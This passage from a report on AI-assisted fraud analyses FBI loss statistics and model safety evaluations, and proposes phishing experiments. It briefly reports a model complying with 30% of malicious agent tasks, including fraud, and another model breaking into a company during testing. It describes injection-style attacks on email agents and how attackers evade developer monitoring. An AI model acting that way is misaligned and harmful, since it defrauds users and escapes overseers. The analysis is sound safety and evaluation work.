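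Some hackers use LLMs less carefully. Paubox, writing about China-linked hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing, lists mixed languages and unnatural sentences as signs of AI-written text. It also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which attackers send harmless emails to gain trust before they send a malicious link. This method is closer to the long scams in the previous section than to a single phishing email. But the article is a second-hand account by a company that sells protection against such emails, and it doesn't show how often the method works.

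### Where people report losing money

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Phishing had the most complaints, but investment fraud caused 40 times the losses that phishing did. The table covers the ten types of crime with the most complaints, apart from identity theft. The losses per complaint are calculated here from the FBI's totals.

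| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses (millions) | Loss per complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 | $1,130 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 | $1,370 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 | $118,500 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1,315 | $19,500 |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 | $8,910 |
| Tech or customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2,135 | $44,700 |
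| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 | $123,000 |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | $363 | $14,700 |
| Confidence or romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 | $40,100 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20,877 | $20,700 |

Investment fraud and business email compromise together made up about 10% of complaints and 56% of losses. Phishing made up 19% of complaints and 1% of losses. About 24% of complaints don't appear under any type, but they account for less than 3% of losses.

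Losses varied widely between victims. Among the 181,565 complaints that involved cryptocurrency, the average loss was about $62,600, but only one person in ten lost more than $100,000. A few very large losses raise the average, so a typical victim probably lost much less.

The FBI also gives figures for 2023, so the growth in total losses can be split into growth in the number of complaints multiplied by growth in the loss per complaint.

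| Type of crime, 2025 compared with 2023 | Complaints | Loss per complaint | Total losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | ×1.84 | ×1.03 | ×1.89 |
| Government impersonation | ×2.28 | ×0.89 | ×2.02 |
| Confidence or romance fraud | ×1.30 | ×1.10 | ×1.42 |
| Business email compromise | ×1.15 | ×0.90 | ×1.03 |

Almost all the growth in investment fraud losses came from more people reporting them, while the average loss hardly changed. The average loss from business email compromise fell. So criminals do not seem to have become much better at taking more from each victim in these years. They may have contacted more people, persuaded a larger share of them, or both. Victims may also have become more likely to report their losses.

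### Why crime types don't separate personalisation from volume

The table doesn't show that personalisation causes the larger losses, because its categories don't reliably separate high-volume phishing from personalised business email compromise. This is partly because each complaint has only one type, even though phishing is often the first step in another crime. If an employee gives away a password and a fraudster uses the account to redirect a payment, the loss may appear under business email compromise, with nothing under phishing.

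The loss per phishing complaint is small partly because of how the FBI sorts complaints. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, and its warning about this crime describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. Account takeover is not one of the FBI's main crime types, so these losses must appear under other headings. They exceed the $216 million total for phishing, so at least $144 million of them must belong to other types. The complaints that remain under phishing probably include many from people who reported a suspicious message but lost nothing.

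The counts can also change for reasons other than crime. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose almost 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. A change in how people filed complaints or how the FBI sorted them seems a more likely cause than a wave of attacks on older people alone.

Investment fraud combines volume and personalisation, since scammers contact many people and then adapt to those who reply. But the FBI records all the resulting loss under one heading.

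Large losses also don't require personal facts. In tech support fraud and government impersonation, a caller can claim to be from a software company or the Social Security Administration without knowing anything about the person who answers. A call-centre network in Noida, India, used these stories on more than 600 Americans, who reported losing over $48.7 million, an average of about $80,000 each. The caller can adapt once the conversation starts, but the opening story would suit almost any American adult.

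How much people lose depends heavily on how much they have. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims under 20 about $20,000 each, victims in their twenties $25,400, and those aged 60 or over $202,000. The type of scam was the same, so most of this tenfold gap probably comes from older victims having more savings, not from better messages.

One case of business email compromise shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email, apparently from the company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The email was specific to the buyer's circumstances, and the FBI describes it as "compromised", which suggests that the fraudster had broken into a real account. Good timing and access to that account may have mattered more than the wording.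 The loss could be so large because the buyer had the money ready to send.

The same case shows how the need to move stolen money through bank accounts can limit losses. The FBI's recovery team got the bank account frozen. The account's owner was also a victim, whom scammers had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. When a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account the next month, the bank recognised the problem and the payment could be recalled. Over the year, the team handled cases involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft and froze 58% of it.

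### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, or 2.2% of the total. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, of which about $632 million was from investment fraud. The next table shows some of the main types of complaint, again with new calculations of the losses per complaint.

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of that type | Loss per complaint with AI | Loss per complaint overall |
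|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $12,800 | $1,130 |
| Confidence or romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech or customer support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The average loss is about twice as high in complaints that mention AI, mostly because investment fraud is much more common among them. Excluding investment fraud, the average is about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints. Romance and tech support victims who mentioned AI lost less than average. Business email compromise victims who mentioned it lost more, but there were only 135 of them, so a few large payments could account for the difference. The types in the FBI's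 AI breakdown fall short of the stated totals by about 8,900 complaints and $95 million.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI at all. The count could therefore include someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI, even if the scammers used none, but it would exclude a victim who chatted with an LLM for weeks and believed it was a person.

The second error is probably large. Hao and colleagues estimated that LLMs wrote at least 14% of the business email compromise emails in their collection in April 2025. If the same share of such frauds reported to the FBI that year had involved AI, there would have been about 3,500 AI-related complaints instead of 135. The collection contains attempts that a filter caught, while the FBI complaints mostly concern attempts that reached someone. But a gap of 26 to one suggests that few victims know or mention how a fraudster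 wrote an email.

The FBI draws a similar conclusion from investment fraud, where total losses are far above the $632 million linked to AI. It takes this gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most of these scammers did not use AI. Gressel and colleagues' interviews suggest that AI use falls between these two accounts, since they describe scammers who used ChatGPT but had not fully automated their conversations.

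The FBI describes investment scammers who can use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each possible victim. If this is common, AI increases both personalisation and volume in investment fraud, the largest category of loss. We can't tell from the complaint figures how much each contributes to the losses.

Many losses are never reported to the FBI. In 2025, the agency contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud as part of an operation to stop such scams early, and 78% did not know they were being scammed, so they had no reason to report it. Other victims may not report their losses because they are too ashamed or expect no help.

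Under-reporting is unlikely to change the order of the categories, though. For phishing to match investment fraud, the share of phishing losses that people report would have to be a fortieth of the share for investment fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports, also ranks investment scams first, with losses of $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. Some victims may have complained to both agencies, so adding the two totals could count their losses twice.

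### The claim that spear phishing causes 66% of breaches

To show the power of personalisation, security companies often say that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of emails but causes 66% of breaches (cases in which an intruder gets access to an organisation's data). Taken literally, this would mean that a spear phishing email leads, on average, to at least 1,900 times as many breaches as any other email.

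The first number is a share of emails and the second a share of breaches. Most emails are ordinary messages that could never cause a breach, so including them in the comparison makes spear phishing look far more dangerous. A fairer comparison would be with bulk phishing. Heiding and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 1% for phishing's share of emails. If that is right, and if bulk phishing caused all the other breaches, the ratio would fall from 1,900 to about 17. If many of those breaches didn't involve email, the ratio would be higher, but then we couldn't use the two numbers to compare spear phishing with bulk phishing.

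The 66% is also hard to reconcile with the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon. According to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*, the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers most often got in through software flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches and overtook stolen passwords for the first time. Spear phishing therefore can't account for 66%. Some attackers may have used spear phishing to steal the passwords they later used, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. Even the much wider category of breaches with a "human element" made up only 62% of the total, according to Mimecast, another security company, which used the same data.

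Both numbers depend on what counts as spear phishing. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had a panel of LLMs sort 6,000 real phishing emails from an industry database, and the panel classed 65.6% of them as spear phishing. Two people checked 200 of the decisions and disagreed with two. Yet the emails classed as spear phishing scored 8.6% for personalisation, compared with 75% to 92% for emails the researchers generated from people's Instagram posts. Under a definition this broad, spear phishing could cause most phishing-related breaches simply because it is so common, and most of those emails would contain little or nothing personal.

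Even with a strict definition and accurate counts, the claim would not show that personalisation caused the breaches. Attackers who research their targets also choose them more carefully. They may go after people with access to important systems, write from a hacked account, or keep trying after a first failure. Any of these could lead to more breaches even with a generic email. Among comparable people at Braunschweig, personalised emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, far below 1,900.

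A count of breaches also gives every breach the same weight, whether the intruder copied a list of email addresses or emptied a company's bank account. In 2025 the FBI received reports of $435 million in losses from data breaches at organisations, about a twentieth of the reported losses from investment fraud, where victims usually send the money themselves.

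## What tests of dangerous capabilities should measure

Crime statistics record losses without showing what caused them. A controlled test can vary one thing, such as how closely a message fits its target, and hold the rest constant. AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing a model, but their published tests of deception cover only one or two of the stages between sending a message and causing a loss.

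### What existing tests measure

Researchers mainly use four methods to test how well a model deceives or persuades. The table compares them with the factors in the formula for expected loss.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People rate messages they know are part of a study | A rough guide to the response rate | Real behaviour and all the other factors |
| A model tries to deceive another AI system | Response or conversion in a simulated target | Whether people would react in the same way |
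| People receive test emails without knowing which ones are tests | Response rate, and sometimes part of conversion | Volume, loss per victim and usually filtering |
| People state their opinions before and after a message or conversation | Change in belief | Every factor, except where a scam depends on changing beliefs |

None of these methods measures how many people an attacker could reach, and few studies record what the attack would cost.

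xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a test with a simulated target. In MakeMeSay, a game from OpenAI, one model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword. It loses if it uses the word itself or if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against a small model, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI calls the benchmark particularly simple and concludes that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

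MakeMeSay tests whether a model can get a small model to say a word, which has little in common with fraud, so failing it is not reassuring even though the test is easy. MakeMeSay also may not track a model's general ability, since Grok 4.20 beat Grok 4 on seven of the eight other capability tests in the same table.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that tests manipulation on people. The researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups: no AI, AI with explicit steering, or AI without it. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act, and debrief them. Recording actions as well as opinions brings the test closer to measuring actual losses.

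Other tests measure whether a model will help with harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* counts how often models try to persuade someone of something harmful, whether or not they succeed. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried on about a quarter of clearly harmful topics. The newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro tried more often than its predecessor. Grok 4.20 refused nearly all harmful requests in chat but broke the rules in 30% of a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, including fraud.

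A model that refuses is less useful to a criminal. But many phishing emails look like ordinary conference invitations or staff surveys, so a model may have no reason to refuse to write one.

### When the target is an AI system

Simulated targets are most informative when the real target would also be an AI system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "dots", AI agents that handle their users' email and other tasks. In each of 100 test runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks in which another model tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.

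Even this result can't rule out profitable bulk fraud. If the attempts were independent, finding no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 5,500 (the 95% limit). Heiding and colleagues estimate that a successful attack yields $136 and an email costs one cent to send, so an attacker would need only one success in 13,600 emails to break even. But the attempts were not fully independent, because each agent received 166 of them. If each run counts as a single attempt, up to 3% of agents could give in to at least one of the emails.

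### What the current rules cover

OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. A model would be rated "Critical", the highest level, if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Under those rules, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category.

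OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion in April 2025. It now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
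- The outcome is new, in the sense that the same people could not achieve it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI also omits persuasion from its research categories, the risks it studies but does not yet track. It instead handles persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

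Some phishing could still count under the cybersecurity category. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. An AI system that used phishing to break into company networks might meet this threshold, but one that talked thousands of people into fake investments probably would not.

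According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The reasons were the cyber abilities of its Astra model and a break-in by another model during testing, rather than fraud. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for self-improvement. It gives no rating for persuasion.

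Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A company representative told Axios that the new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an "exploratory" threshold. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and if this could reasonably be expected to increase severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

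Google recommends protecting such a model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but not the costlier security it recommends for models that speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. Google also has a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, although "significant" describes the harm from many frauds better than "severe" does.

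Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of possible severe risk. The framework does not put a number on "substantially", which leaves much to the company's judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

European rules also cover manipulation. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a template for developers based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The template lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. A developer that adopted the template would have to assess manipulation, which OpenAI's framework doesn't require.

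These rules mostly concern changes in belief, and xAI cites large-scale disinformation as its reason for testing manipulation. But much phishing works even if the victim trusts the sender only for a moment.

### Capability thresholds or usage rules

OpenAI argues that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for regulation or its existing usage restrictions.

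Fraud seems to fail at least two of OpenAI's criteria. Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 were about $21 billion. They would have to grow almost tenfold to reach $200 billion, although unreported losses and losses in other countries would add to the total. Fraud losses also build up one victim at a time, which gives banks, police and developers time to respond. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money in the cases it handled.

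In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agrees that persuasion often needs a response from society but finds OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive".

A harm can count as new if it becomes cheaper to cause or possible at a larger scale, so the criterion that a harm must be new excludes less than it seems to. Scammers could already write personalised emails in 2021, but writing each one by hand at US wages would have cost about $4, compared with three cents for an automated one.

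Usage rules also work only if the developer can see how people use the model. The Braunschweig researchers ran small open-source models on their own hardware, where no developer could have monitored them or closed an account. For a model that anyone can download, testing before release may be the developer's only chance to prevent misuse.

A threshold for new models achieves little if criminals can already get the same help from a free one. Google's framework allows for this by treating a release as adding less risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. A test should therefore compare a new model with the best tools already available to criminals, including older models.

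Any threshold for fraud would also have to be far lower than OpenAI's old "Critical" level, which was defined as the ability to persuade almost anyone. Fraudsters can cover their costs with one success in about 3,400 emails.

### What developers can see before and after release

Developers can test the quality of a model's messages before release, but they can't observe the volume until people use the model, and they may not see it even then.

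An attacker can use an LLM once to write a generic email, then send it to a million people with ordinary software. The AI developer sees one unremarkable request, while email providers see the million copies. The attacker has to use the model for every target to personalise the same campaign. Each email may look harmless, but thousands of requests from one account for invitations to different people form a pattern. In an automated scam conversation, the developer could see every reply for days or weeks.

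Monitoring by AI developers is therefore best suited to mass personalisation and automated conversation. It can do little about generic bulk messages, which email filters are better placed to catch. Attackers can also avoid monitoring by spreading the work across many accounts or running a model on their own computers.

Monitoring also requires more computing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing required and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI built the system after one of its own models broke into another company, so the 20% figure is only a rough guide to how much computing fraud detection would add. In 30 minutes, one copy of the Braunschweig software could write 40 personalised emails, and a thousand copies could write 40,000. An alert within that time would stop a small campaign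 early but might come too late for a large one.

Thresholds and monitoring can work together. OpenAI's framework lists usage monitoring among the possible safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold, and Google's framework lists account moderation and user verification. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers monitoring and account enforcement after launch. A developer could use a test before release to decide how closely it needs to watch for fraud, even if the result would never justify withholding the model.

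What a test should measure depends on what limits attackers. If they mainly lack convincing messages, response rates matter most. If they mainly lack time, a model could greatly increase losses without writing any better than a person, and a test of message quality would miss that risk. Developers can measure the cost and human work per target, which limit how many people criminals can contact, even though they can't predict the actual number.

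### A better test

A more useful experiment would randomly assign participants to six kinds of email. People would write three and an AI system would write the other three. Each set of three would include one generic kind, one tailored to a group and one personalised.

With all six, researchers could separate the effect of the author from that of the fit. This matters because, in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the AI seemed to offer a large uplift over adapted spam but no detectable uplift over the human experts' group email.

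Everyone in the experiment should have some public information online, so that any of them could receive any kind of email. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing different kinds of people as well as different emails, as in the headline figures from Braunschweig. They should separately record how many people in the wider population have no public information, because personalisation can't help an attacker reach them.

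The human emails should come from several writers, including some with ordinary skills, rather than from a single expert as at Braunschweig.

The researchers should also measure more than clicks. A test login page can record that someone typed a password without storing the password. The researchers should also track reports to the security team, especially the time until the first one. Sending copies to test accounts at several email providers would give a rough estimate of the share delivered, as it did in the study of the Storm botnet.

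Results should include the cost of each success:

cost per success = (research + writing + sending + follow-up work) ÷ number of successes

Measuring cost per click can reverse the order of the results. Assuming US wages and a cost of one cent to send each email, the hand-written emails at Braunschweig, which were the most effective, cost about $17 per click, compared with 38 cents for the LLM's personalised emails and 17 cents for the generic ones. Counting passwords or payments instead of clicks could change the order again.

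For scams that continue as conversations, the test should measure how many conversations one person can run at once with the AI system's help. Researchers could increase the number until the replies get worse or the operator can't keep up. An operator who has to spend five minutes a day on each conversation can manage 96 in an eight-hour day, however fast the model writes. If a better model cuts the time needed to 30 seconds, the same operator can manage 960. A test of one conversation at a time would not detect this tenfold increase.

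### How many people the test needs

Suppose the researchers want to tell a click rate of 6% from one of 10%, roughly the gap between generic and LLM-personalised emails at Braunschweig. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if there is one. The standard formula, with p₁ and p₂ for the two click rates, is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

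The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With rates of 6% and 10%, this gives:

7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 720

Each group needs about 720 people who receive the email, nearly 30 times as many as in each of Heiding and colleagues' groups. Six groups need 4,320 people in total. Public information was available for 4,010 employees at Braunschweig, so one large university would almost be enough. Writing 720 personalised emails by hand would take about 84 hours at seven minutes each.

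The formula assumes that each person's response is independent, but everyone who gets the same email is affected by the same wording. To allow for this, researchers multiply the group size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people who get each email, and ρ is the share of the variation in clicking that is due to which email they got. The two versions of the eclipse email in Bethany and colleagues' trial suggest a ρ of about 0.8%, although two emails are too few for a good estimate.

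If ρ, the correlation between outcomes for people who receive the same email, is 1% and each email goes to 24 people, comparing AI and human group emails requires about 37 different emails and 890 recipients for each author. With seven or fewer emails per author, no number of recipients would be enough, because adding recipients doesn't average out chance differences in wording between emails. Personalised emails largely avoid this problem because each one is different.

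Measuring stolen passwords takes a much larger experiment than measuring clicks. In Hydari and colleagues' data, about a quarter as many people entered their login details as clicked. If the same were true here, the experiment would have to compare rates of 1.5% and 2.5%. That requires about 3,070 people per group, or 18,400 in total. The studies by Hydari and by Ho were close to that size, with more than 19,000 employees each, but not all of those employees would have public information available about them.

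A developer could not run a trial this large for every new model. OpenAI's framework already separates automated tests, which the company runs before each release the framework covers, from "deep dives" such as expert reviews and laboratory studies. A large email experiment would fit among the deep dives. Developers could repeat it when the automated tests showed a big change, and several companies could share the cost.

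### Deceiving people for research

A click trial works only if people don't know which emails are fake, so participants can't give fully informed consent to each message. The Braunschweig experiment reduced this problem with a warning beforehand and an immediate explanation for anyone who clicked. But it was part of mandatory training, and some employees who click may feel humiliated or worry that their manager will find out.

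Researchers could instead ask people to consent to receiving test messages at unspecified times over several months. Volunteers might be more alert than other people, but a long delay between signing up and the first message would reduce this problem. Participants should be able to withdraw, and employers should never see individual results. The messages should avoid subjects such as illness or redundancy, which could cause distress even if participants learn the truth within minutes.

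Personalisation raises two further problems. The software has to collect information about people who may not expect it, and an email that appears to come from a real colleague involves someone who never agreed to take part. Using invented senders and each person's public work would avoid the second problem, but the experiment would then miss the kind of detail that seemed most effective in Francia and colleagues' survey, such as a coworker and a shared project.

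Researchers can't ethically take people's savings to measure the loss per victim. They could give participants a small bonus and see whether a scammer can persuade them to hand it over, but people may be more careless with $5 from a researcher than with their own money. Estimates of the loss per victim will still have to come from crime reports and bank records.

### What simulated targets can replace

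Simulated targets avoid most of these ethical problems and are cheap, at 1.5 cents per conversation in Squire's test. Developers can use them to measure refusals, the cost of each conversation and how many conversations a system can run at once, which depend more on the system that runs the scam than on the target's exact psychology. Developers can also repeat the same test with each new model.

AI buyers can't yet replace people for measuring response and conversion. When Squire's AI sellers took part in the scam, changing the buyers' instructions lowered the payment rate from around 90% to 21%. A developer could therefore get almost any result by choosing different buyers.

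To find out how far to trust simulated targets, researchers could give them the same emails that people receive in the large experiment. The simulation would be useful if it ranked the six kinds of email in the same order as the human results, with similar ratios between them, even if its overall click rate was different. Researchers would have to repeat the check from time to time, because a new model may find ways to persuade a simulated target that don't work on people.
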